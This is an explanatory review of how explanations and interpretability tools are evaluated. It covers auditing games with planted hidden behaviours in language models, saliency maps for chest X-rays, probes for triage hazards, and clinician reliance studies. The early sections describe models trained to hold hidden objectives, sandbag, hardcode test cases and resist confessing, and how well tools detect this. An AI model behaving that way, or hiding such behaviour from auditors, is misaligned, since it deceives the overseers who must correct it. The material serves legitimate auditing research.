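For language models, researchers can plant a behaviour instead of a visual cue. In an auditing game, someone trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and investigators try to work out what the behaviour is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two games from 2025 with human investigators. In one, run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Four teams are too few to give a useful detection rate, since this result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In the other, run by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

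People also can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open language model, and chose 14 behaviours, including subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

The researchers trained each of 14 behaviours into models in two ways, using either example conversations in which the model behaves that way or invented documents that describe it doing so. The models tended to disclose the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers then trained them not to, either with examples of suitable answers alone or with those examples and a penalty for disclosure. Every combination of behaviour and the two training methods at each stage was used, which produced 56 models.

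The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on every model with every set of tools. At the end of each attempt it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
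| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words are given, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools prompt the model in unusual ways, without looking inside it. The helper raised their scores, which were between 34.5% and 35.0% without it. Using these tools with the helper is still more elaborate than plain questioning, so the result doesn't mean that an ordinary conversation is enough to find most hidden behaviours.

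Tools that work on the model's internals helped only with some models. For models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations with the same training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. For this last group, which was the hardest, no tool, including the prompting tools, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

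Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped in one case, where the model was hostile to AI regulation. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified this behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features about regulation and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator did so in 15 of 16.

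In other cases the SAE showed the right feature, but the investigator didn't use it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features about the input and output format of programming contests, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles. The score therefore depends on both the tool and the investigator, and a more capable investigator might score higher with the same SAE.

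The test also measures how often the investigator finds a planted behaviour, but not how often it raises a false alarm, because every model has a planted behaviour and the investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. During the investigations, models adjusted to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. A developer who audits a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, so she would need to know how often the same procedure reports one in a model that has none.

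These tests also require the model to show the planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 of the 13 passed. If an investigator finds nothing in one of the other six, the audit may not be at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that every Llama model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model, but that is an easier standard.

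### Hints that change an answer

Researchers test a language model's account of its own reasoning differently, by asking the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model answers B with the hint and C without it, the hint changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should include the hint's effect.

The sensitivity of the self-explanations is the share of answers changed by a hint for which the model's explanation mentions the hint's influence. To count false alarms, researchers also need questions where the hint agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. Without them, a model that mentioned the hint's influence every time would score perfectly, even though its explanations would not show which answers the hint had changed. Researchers should also run each version of a question several times, because a language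 model can change its answer by chance.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used a test with both kinds of question. They also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added the user's own opinion as the hint. To find out whether training could make models better at explaining themselves, they trained two Qwen models on records of how small edits to a prompt had changed the models' behaviour. None of the records came from the hint tests.

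After training, both models were substantially better at predicting whether removing the hint would change their answer. Training them to write explanations in their own words helped less. The larger model's accuracy at identifying the hint's influence rose from 0.59 to 0.68, but the smaller model's did not improve. Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that was given only the conversation, scored 0.64.

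A self-explanation would be especially valuable if the model had information about its own workings that an outsider lacked. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own, so in this experiment, another model could learn everything in the self-reports from the same records. Earlier studies with hints had conflicting results, and larger models may differ.

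Other language models also read the written explanations and tried to predict how the original model would respond to changed prompts. The explanations helped weak models but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

A hint is also an unusually simple influence, since the researcher knows what it is and which answer it suggests. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions with hints but by only 2 on more general questions. A good score with hints may therefore be weak evidence about explanations of a medical diagnosis, where many facts about the patient contribute to the answer.

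### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

The main objection to planted behaviours is that training them in may leave traces that natural behaviours don't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), using 33 models given narrow extra training, for example on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, then averaged the difference between their activations over the first five words or word fragments of each text.

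The text had nothing to do with cakes, yet the average difference pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers scaled up the difference and added it to the model's activations, the model began to write about baking in reply to unrelated requests. An AI investigator given such results, and up to five exchanges with the models, identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

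Minder and colleagues attribute the 91% mostly to the narrow training, so a hospital could be misled if it took the figure as evidence that interpretability tools are very good at finding hidden behaviours. The training examples were all about one subject, and the model learned to keep that subject slightly active even when it was irrelevant. Broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left few or no detectable traces, so a harmful habit that a model picked up that way might be much harder to find.

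They suggest mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten about the planted subject weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the investigator could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well.

A behaviour may also be easier to find simply because the model shows it more often. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. To control for frequency, they adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then used several tools to look for the habit on unrelated prompts.

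How easily the tools found the habit still depended heavily on the training method. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in models trained directly. The researchers also trained new models on those models' answers, which passed on the habit. The oracle's success rate fell to 16.3% in the new models. This may be because the original training examples had an unnatural style that left its own trace, while the new models learned from ordinary-looking answers.

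Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons with the oracle, it made the habit harder to find in two, easier in two, and about as easy in four. This may differ from the earlier result because Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the habit constant, whereas mixing weakened some of the planted beliefs in the earlier study. The two studies also measured detection differently.

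The study's most realistic method for giving a model a habit was to rebuild one stage of its original training with the habit included in the data. Habits instilled this way were usually among the hardest to find. However, the models had only about a billion weights, and none of the habits was dangerous or involved deceiving anyone. The tools also generally worked best when they could compare a model with a version from before it learned the habit, which a developer may not have for a real model.

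Researchers can respond to the objection by planting behaviours in many ways and reporting the results for each separately. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this, and Sheshadri and colleagues did it to some extent with their four kinds of training. It gives a range of detection rates instead of one figure. A developer still has to argue that the detection rate for the flaws she is worried about falls within that range, and nobody yet knows which kind of planted behaviour best resembles a natural one.

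### Behaviours that nobody planted

Another way to answer the objection is to find natural behaviours and establish their causes by experiment. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system to do this. It runs a language model on prompts, mostly from real conversations, looks for surprising answers, and edits the prompts to see which changes make those answers disappear.

In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function could return values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the system renamed the two parameters a and b, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, and nobody had trained it to make this mistake.

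The researchers turned such experiments into a test of interpretability tools. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. Sometimes Opus could also use a tool that reads activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a network that describes activations in words.

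None of the three tools improved the predictor's answers for either model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when the researchers tried to improve how the tools were used. The tools did change individual answers, but they missed the relevant information or misled the predictor often enough to offset the cases where they helped.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from auditing games to what the tools have to find. A planted habit often shows up in the activations as a subject unrelated to the conversation, such as cakes in a conversation about physics. The cause of a natural mistake is usually something already in the prompt, such as the names "max" and "min", so a tool that reports that the model is processing those names gives the predictor no new information. The predictor needs the connection between the names and the error,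 which the tools rarely supplied. The verbal descriptions stated such a connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the tools, because the task changed along with the behaviours. In an auditing game, the investigator has to discover an unknown behaviour, while here the predictor knew the behaviour and had to judge a possible cause. The researchers also limited the tools to reading activations, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Tools that intervene on internal components might do better. Some of the effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score.

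Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested an idea that researchers could then check in other ways. Defenders of these tools often say this is their main use. In one case, a model answered an English question in Russian, and the tool pointed to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. When the researchers gave Opus a description of each behaviour without the cause, it could guess the cause in all four cases. This suggests the tool wasn't needed for these ideas, although people who already knew the causes wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess.

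## Explanations compared with expert judgement and model behaviour in medicine

Researchers don't plant the real flaws in a medical classifier, so they have no known answers to check its explanations against. They have instead compared the explanations with things they can observe, such as a doctor's judgement of where the disease is, or the model's behaviour when someone changes its input or activations. These comparisons help test whether explanations can do what doctors hope. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026), a review of recent research, still gives as a main reason for explanations that they let doctors notice when a model relies on image artefacts or on the biases of one institution.

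### Heat maps scored against outlines of disease

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One collection had outlines of collapsed lungs, and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. The team trained networks to predict whether the disease was present, without using these marks, and then measured how well each saliency map matched the marks.

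Their measure treats each pixel of the map as a prediction. At any brightness cut-off, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A lower cut-off highlights more pixels, which raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve combines the results for all cut-offs into one score. A perfect map scores 1, and a map of random dots scores about the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which is small for most collapsed lungs.

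| What produced the map | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest saliency method (a smoothed version of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marks on other patients' films | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average map is the same for every patient and does not depend on the classifier. Only XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than this average.

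Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained to locate disease when doctors need to know where it is. This is sensible for finding a collapsed lung, but the network is separate from the original classifier, so its output gives no information about why that classifier reached its diagnosis.

XRAI also failed the team's randomisation test on both collections. Its maps for a trained network and for a randomised one were more alike than its maps for two different films. With two other methods, the randomised network's maps matched the boxes marking pneumonia better than the trained network's maps did. So a map can match an expert's marks fairly well for reasons unrelated to what the classifier learned.

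The team then trained the same network design twice and compared the two sets of maps on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. XRAI's maps were the most repeatable, scoring 0.64 for collapsed lungs and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, scored 0.18 and 0.27. When the second network had a different design, XRAI's scores fell to 0.49 and 0.75.

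These figures are hard to interpret because two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different parts of a film, and faithful maps of them should then differ. A method that ignored the network altogether would also be perfectly repeatable. XRAI failed the randomisation test, so some of its stability may come from insensitivity to the network. Even so, if doctors have reviewed the heat maps from one version of a classifier and the developer retrains it, the doctors need to review the new maps.

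### How closely radiologists agree with each other

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven saliency methods with a human benchmark for ten findings, including collapsed lungs, enlarged hearts and support devices such as tubes. Two radiologists drew reference outlines, and three others marked the same films independently to provide the benchmark. This comparison was needed because a saliency method's low score would mean less if radiologists also disagreed about where the disease was.

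They used two measures, intersection over union and hit rate. Intersection over union is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 100 pixels and a map marks 200, of which 60 are inside the outline, the result is 60/240, or 0.25. The hit rate is more lenient: it is the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally did best among the seven methods. In the July 2022 version of the study, its overlap with the reference outlines was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists' on average, and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. Its overlap was 76.2% lower than theirs for lung lesions but 56.1% higher for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Its hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding. The radiologists' overlap never exceeded 0.72, so even expert outlines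 are a rough reference.

Some of the gap comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Its maps had 14 by 14 cells, and the films were usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered roughly 143 by 143 pixels. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular findings, which such a grid can't outline even if the network locates them exactly.

The maps also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. Saporta and colleagues suggest that doctors might use the maps more safely in those cases. But the correlation across all findings was weak (0.285, where 1 would be perfect), and a classifier that relies on chest drains may be very confident whenever an X-ray shows one.

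The most puzzling result is for support devices, which the network detected very well, with an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen film with the finding higher than a randomly chosen film without it. Yet the brightest point of the map landed on the device only 35.7% of the time, compared with over 90% for the radiologists. Grad-CAM may have failed to show that the network was using the device, or the network may have inferred the device from other signs of serious illness, which the map showed correctly.

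### Why an outline cannot test faithfulness

Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when a saliency map misses the disease, they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method is at fault. The map may faithfully show that the network relies on the wrong cue, or it may misrepresent a sound network. They call the second case their "nightmare scenario", because a bad map might lead a hospital to reject a good classifier.

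Maps that land on the disease are equally ambiguous, which gives four combinations.

| | Plausible: the map lies on the disease | Implausible: the map lies elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The model uses that area, though possibly a drain or another cue inside it | The model uses something else, and the map exposes this |
| Unfaithful | The model may use something else, and the map hides this | The model may be sound, and the map discredits it |

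Comparing a saliency map with a radiologist's outline shows whether the map highlights the area the radiologist marked, but not whether it faithfully reflects what the model used to make its prediction.

Choosing an explanation method by its agreement with experts can favour the less faithful one. Suppose a classifier relies on the edge of the collapsed lung in 60 films and on a chest tube outside the radiologist's outline in another 40. A faithful method would agree with the radiologist on only 60 films. A method that always highlighted the collapsed lung would agree on all 100 but misidentify what the classifier relied on in 40. Arun and colleagues raise this problem with their own scores, since much of a chest tube may lie outside the outline of the collapsed lung. They add that low lung volumes, or the look of a film from a portable machine, may suggest that the patient is hospitalised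 and therefore more likely to have pneumonia.

Replacing experts' outlines with records of their gaze doesn't help. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used recordings of where radiologists looked and found the closest match in a network with built-in spatial attention. That design is modelled on human vision, which makes the network's maps look more like a radiologist's gaze, but the network and the radiologist could still use different details of the same area.

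Newer work has extended these comparisons to other systems, but the difficulty remains. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 saliency maps from a conventional network for three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The paper's own design produces attention maps, and the comparison supports the claim that these are better at pointing to lesions. That claim is narrower than the paper's conclusion that its design is easier to explain.

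*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) tested whether language models that can read images could locate findings on the X-rays from Saporta and colleagues' study, and compared their hit rates with those of Grad-CAM and the radiologists. This is a useful test of whether a model can find disease, but a model may give the right location when asked and still have based its diagnosis on something else.

In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average score of the explanation techniques they tried. One objected that a map showed where the system was focusing but not whether it was confident.

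### Heat maps that led to experiments

Saliency maps have been much more useful when researchers treated them as hypotheses to test. A good example is a 2021 study by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Early in the pandemic, several groups had reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. The developers had often taken the X-rays of COVID patients from one source and the other X-rays from elsewhere, so a network could do well by recognising the source.

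DeGrave and his co-authors trained networks on data of this kind. They did extremely well on new films from the same sources but considerably worse on films from other hospitals. That drop showed there was a problem, but not what the networks were relying on.

The saliency maps often highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers put on a film to mark the patient's left or right side. The team also trained a second kind of network to make films resemble those of the opposite group, and it changed some of the same details. When the team edited films directly, for example by swapping the markers on a COVID film and a non-COVID film, the networks' predictions shifted.

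The conclusion doesn't depend on the maps being faithful. If the maps had been wrong about the markers, exchanging the markers would have made little difference, and the team would have lost only some time. The maps were valuable for choosing what to edit, because a film contains far too many details to edit them all.

A test at another hospital could not have replaced this work. DeGrave and his co-authors warn that a shortcut may still work at a new hospital, for example if both hospitals X-ray their sickest patients with portable machines. Even when accuracy falls, the cause may be unclear. Borra and colleagues describe a study of 5,478 prostate scans from 13 European centres, in which AUROC fell by 0.05 on average when researchers tested a model on scans from a different manufacturer or protocol. A drop of that size could come from a shortcut, poorer images or different patients.

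Saliency maps may have worked better here than in Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments because DeGrave and his co-authors knew that the films came from different sources, and so already had reason to be suspicious. The markers were also visible objects in a definite place, unlike the blurred background that the methods struggled with in the 2022 experiments.

DeGrave and his co-authors conclude that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches patients. Their study is good evidence for requiring developers to look for shortcuts this way. It is much weaker evidence that a classifier has no shortcuts if its maps look sensible, because nobody knows how many shortcuts the maps missed.

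### Hazards in the activations and in the answers

Researchers can also compare what they read from a model's activations with what the model does. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for triage, which means picking out the patients who need urgent help. The 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues cite comes from this comparison.

The study used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200, and the other 200 were anonymised messages about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained a hazard, such as a dangerous combination of drugs. A language model read each case and recommended what to do. A program then searched the model's answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor", and counted the hazard as detected if it found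 such a phrase.

Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. Basu and colleagues trained a probe to predict the physicians' judgement from Qwen's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer. They subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 to get a gap of 53 percentage points, and concluded that the model "knows" about most hazards but fails to act on them.

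The subtraction mixes AUROC, which measures how well a score ranks cases, with sensitivity, which depends on the alarm threshold. The published figures allow a fairer comparison of sensitivity with sensitivity. The probe classified 96.25% of cases correctly, so it made 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it found 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6%. The gap in sensitivity is therefore at least 44 points, which is fairly close to the headline figure.

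The phrase search is a more serious problem. Qwen was told that a care coordinator had shared the message, so it often addressed the coordinator. The program therefore missed sound advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a more flexible search, Qwen detected 105 hazards, or 72.9%. That reduces the sensitivity gap to between 17 and 27 points, and Basu and colleagues get 25 by their own method. About half of the apparent failures to act seem to have been differences in wording.

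It is also doubtful that the probe measured Qwen's knowledge of hazards. Of the cases the physician wrote, 66% contained a hazard, compared with 6% of the real messages. A probe that detected only the physician's writing style, and labelled all of those cases hazardous, would correctly classify 320 of the 400 cases, giving 80% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.83. Qwen's answers, as the original search scored them, were correct in only 70% of cases.

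The probe also did nearly as well in the earliest layer (AUROC 0.964) as in the best one. Most of the information it used was therefore available before Qwen had done much processing, probably in the words of the message. Probes on random versions of the language model BERT could likewise classify film reviews better than chance. Basu and colleagues report no probe results for a randomised Qwen or for the two sources separately. Either would help to show how much of the 0.982 reflects something Qwen had learned about medical danger.

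### Attempts to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues then asked whether they could use what they had found inside the models to correct the answers. If a feature or direction controls whether a model reports a hazard, changing it should change what the model reports.

They used Qwen and a second model, Steerling-8B, which its developer, Guide Labs, presents as inherently interpretable. Steerling passes information through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, and users can turn each concept up or down. The table gives the strongest results for each type of intervention, with a random comparison for Steerling.

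| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: turn off concepts linked to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: turn off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related SAE features to the level typical of detected hazards, or twice that level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push activations in layer 22 towards those of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
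| Qwen: the same in layer 23, with a stronger push | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling result is evidence against the developer's description of the model, at least for this task. Turning off hazard concepts should have made the model miss more hazards, but it corrected some misses, and turning off random concepts had about the same effect. Nearly all the concepts were almost inactive, with 99.92% of recorded values below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the relevant information in Steerling probably bypasses the named concepts.

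The sparse autoencoder produced 3,695 features with a statistically significant link to hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect. Basu and colleagues think that Qwen's later layers compensated for the change. The edit may also not have properly taken effect, since editing random features changed nothing either. They could have checked this by making an edit that was certain to alter the answer. The autoencoder was also poor by current standards. Basu and colleagues trained it on activations from only these 400 cases, and an average of 1,455 features were active for each word or word fragment, which is too many for a sparse autoencoder.

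Pushing Qwen's activations worked better, but only when the push was strong enough. At low strength, the layer 23 method corrected five hazards and lost five, while a random direction corrected seven and lost seven. At medium strength, the method clearly outperformed the random direction. The team ran out of computing time before they could compare the two at the highest strength, which gave the best result in the table. They also tested the direction on the same cases they used to calculate it, so the method might do worse on new patients.

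The phrase search also complicates this result. The direction runs from the average "missed" case to the average "detected" one, but about half of the missed cases may have received good advice in words the search did not look for. Pushing Qwen in that direction could therefore have made it more likely to write "call your doctor" without making it better at recognising danger.

Despite these weaknesses, the experiment is a useful warning to anyone who plans to find and correct a model's mistakes through its internals. Thousands of features were associated with hazards, and a probe could predict the hazards almost perfectly, but the researchers could not reliably use either to change the model's answers.

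Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm instead, with a person reviewing the cases it flags. The alarm would have to work on real messages, but only 12 of the 144 hazards came from real messages. Even if the probe caught all 12, its true sensitivity on real messages could plausibly be as low as 74%.

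## Experiments on how explanations change human decisions

An alarm like the one Basu and colleagues propose protects patients only if the people who review the flagged cases respond sensibly. Heat maps and written explanations also depend on how their readers respond. Researchers can test this by showing some people an explanation and others only the system's output, then comparing their decisions. Safety depends on whether people follow the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

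### Appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from reliance, which is how far a system changes someone's answer. They call reliance appropriate when a person relies on the model where it outperforms them and ignores it where it does worse. Over-reliance is relying on a model that does worse, and under-reliance is ignoring one that does better.

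For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means accepting correct outputs and overruling wrong ones. Suppose doctors read 100 X-rays with a classifier that gets 80 of them right. The counts below are made up.

| | Output only | Output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted (over-reliance) | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 76 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

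With explanations, the doctors' accuracy rises from 76% to 81%, but they also accept 13 wrong outputs instead of 8. Accuracy improves because the classifier is usually right, so anything that makes doctors agree with it more often tends to help. If the classifier were right about only half of the films, the same changes in behaviour would lower accuracy from 70% to about 64%. In this example, explanations improve accuracy only if the classifier is right more than two-thirds of the time.

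The average also counts all mistakes equally. The five extra wrong outputs might all be missed collapsed lungs, while the ten errors the doctors avoided might all be false alarms. A hospital could then reasonably prefer the display without explanations, even though its average is worse.

### Early experiments outside medicine

Two well-known experiments from 2021 tested ordinary people on low-stakes tasks. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some could see how the model weighed each input, and others saw only its estimate. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its estimates. But they were no better at following those estimates when that would have helped, and seeing a model's workings made people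 worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra detail overloaded them.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so each had a chance to correct the other. Participants judged whether reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI's help made them more accurate, but adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

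### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Doctors have knowledge that these participants lacked, and might use an explanation to recognise a bad model. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

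The clinicians first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one, such as one that overestimated the likelihood of pneumonia in older patients. The study randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see image-based explanations and 231 to see only the predictions.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
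|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | |
| Standard model | 76% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanation | 77% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 62% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanation | 64% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The harm from the biased model was much larger than the benefit from the standard model. Explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost with the biased model, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations may have had a moderate benefit that the study was too small to confirm. They are unlikely to cancel the harm, since even 7.2 points is well short of the full loss.

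In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. This is hard with a heat map. If a model overestimates the risk of pneumonia in older patients, a heat map of the X-ray can at most highlight signs of age, such as thin bones. Even if the map is perfectly faithful, the doctor would have to notice that the bones are highlighted, work out why, and conclude that the prediction is worthless.

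### Two ways of explaining the same X-ray

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two forms of explanation in *Care to Explain?*. The 220 physicians in the study, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system called ChestAId. A local explanation drew a box around the part of the X-ray that had led to the advice. A global explanation showed a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, with a note that the system had found them similar. Each physician saw only one kind of explanation and received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

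| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 541 of 583 (92.8%) | 617 of 723 (85.3%) |
| Wrong | 45 of 191 (23.6%) | 62 of 238 (26.1%) |
| All | 586 of 774 (75.7%) | 679 of 961 (70.7%) |

The boxes raised average accuracy by five points, and the whole gain came from cases with correct advice. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with boxes than without, although the difference was small enough to be chance. One X-ray showed a dislocation where the collarbone meets the breastbone. With a box and correct advice, all 75 physicians got it right, but with a box and wrong advice, only 3 of 23 did.

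Prinster and colleagues also measured simple trust, which they define as how quickly a physician's diagnosis aligns with the advice. The boxes increased simple trust whether the advice was right or wrong. But the two groups rated the advice as similarly useful, so asking physicians about the explanations would not have revealed this effect.

The benefit of the boxes also depended on the reader's specialty and the system's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, the boxes helped radiologists when stated confidence was low and other physicians when it was high.

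The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a box is better than no explanation. ChestAId also didn't use a real model. Radiologists drew the boxes and chose the typical images. The boxes therefore helped by showing physicians where to look, and a hospital can't cite that benefit as evidence that an explanation of its own classifier is faithful.

### Language models that argue for their answers

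A language model can explain its reasons in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive than a box. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing problems with five possible drugs each. The students divided 100 points among the drugs, saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasoning. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, and the students had averaged 62% on similar questions without help.

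The explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when GPT-4o was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when GPT-4o was wrong. Out of 1,000 decisions, that is about 46 more correct answers where the advice was right and 13 fewer where it was wrong, a net gain of about 3.3 points. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives 4.3 and 4.6 points for the same number of students and decisions, which reduces the net gain to about 1.9 points, so the exact sizes are unsettled.

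Telling the students how sure the system was did not stop explanations from misleading them. Some students saw one recommended drug, and others saw the top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered the students' scores by 3.1 points in the first format and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues think that the probabilities left the students unsure and that the explanation then swayed them toward the wrong drug.

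They propose showing explanations selectively, for example only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and project from the experiment's results that this would be worth more than always showing them. The projection depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong.

Solan (2026) reports in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* that, in another randomised trial, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced junior medical students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

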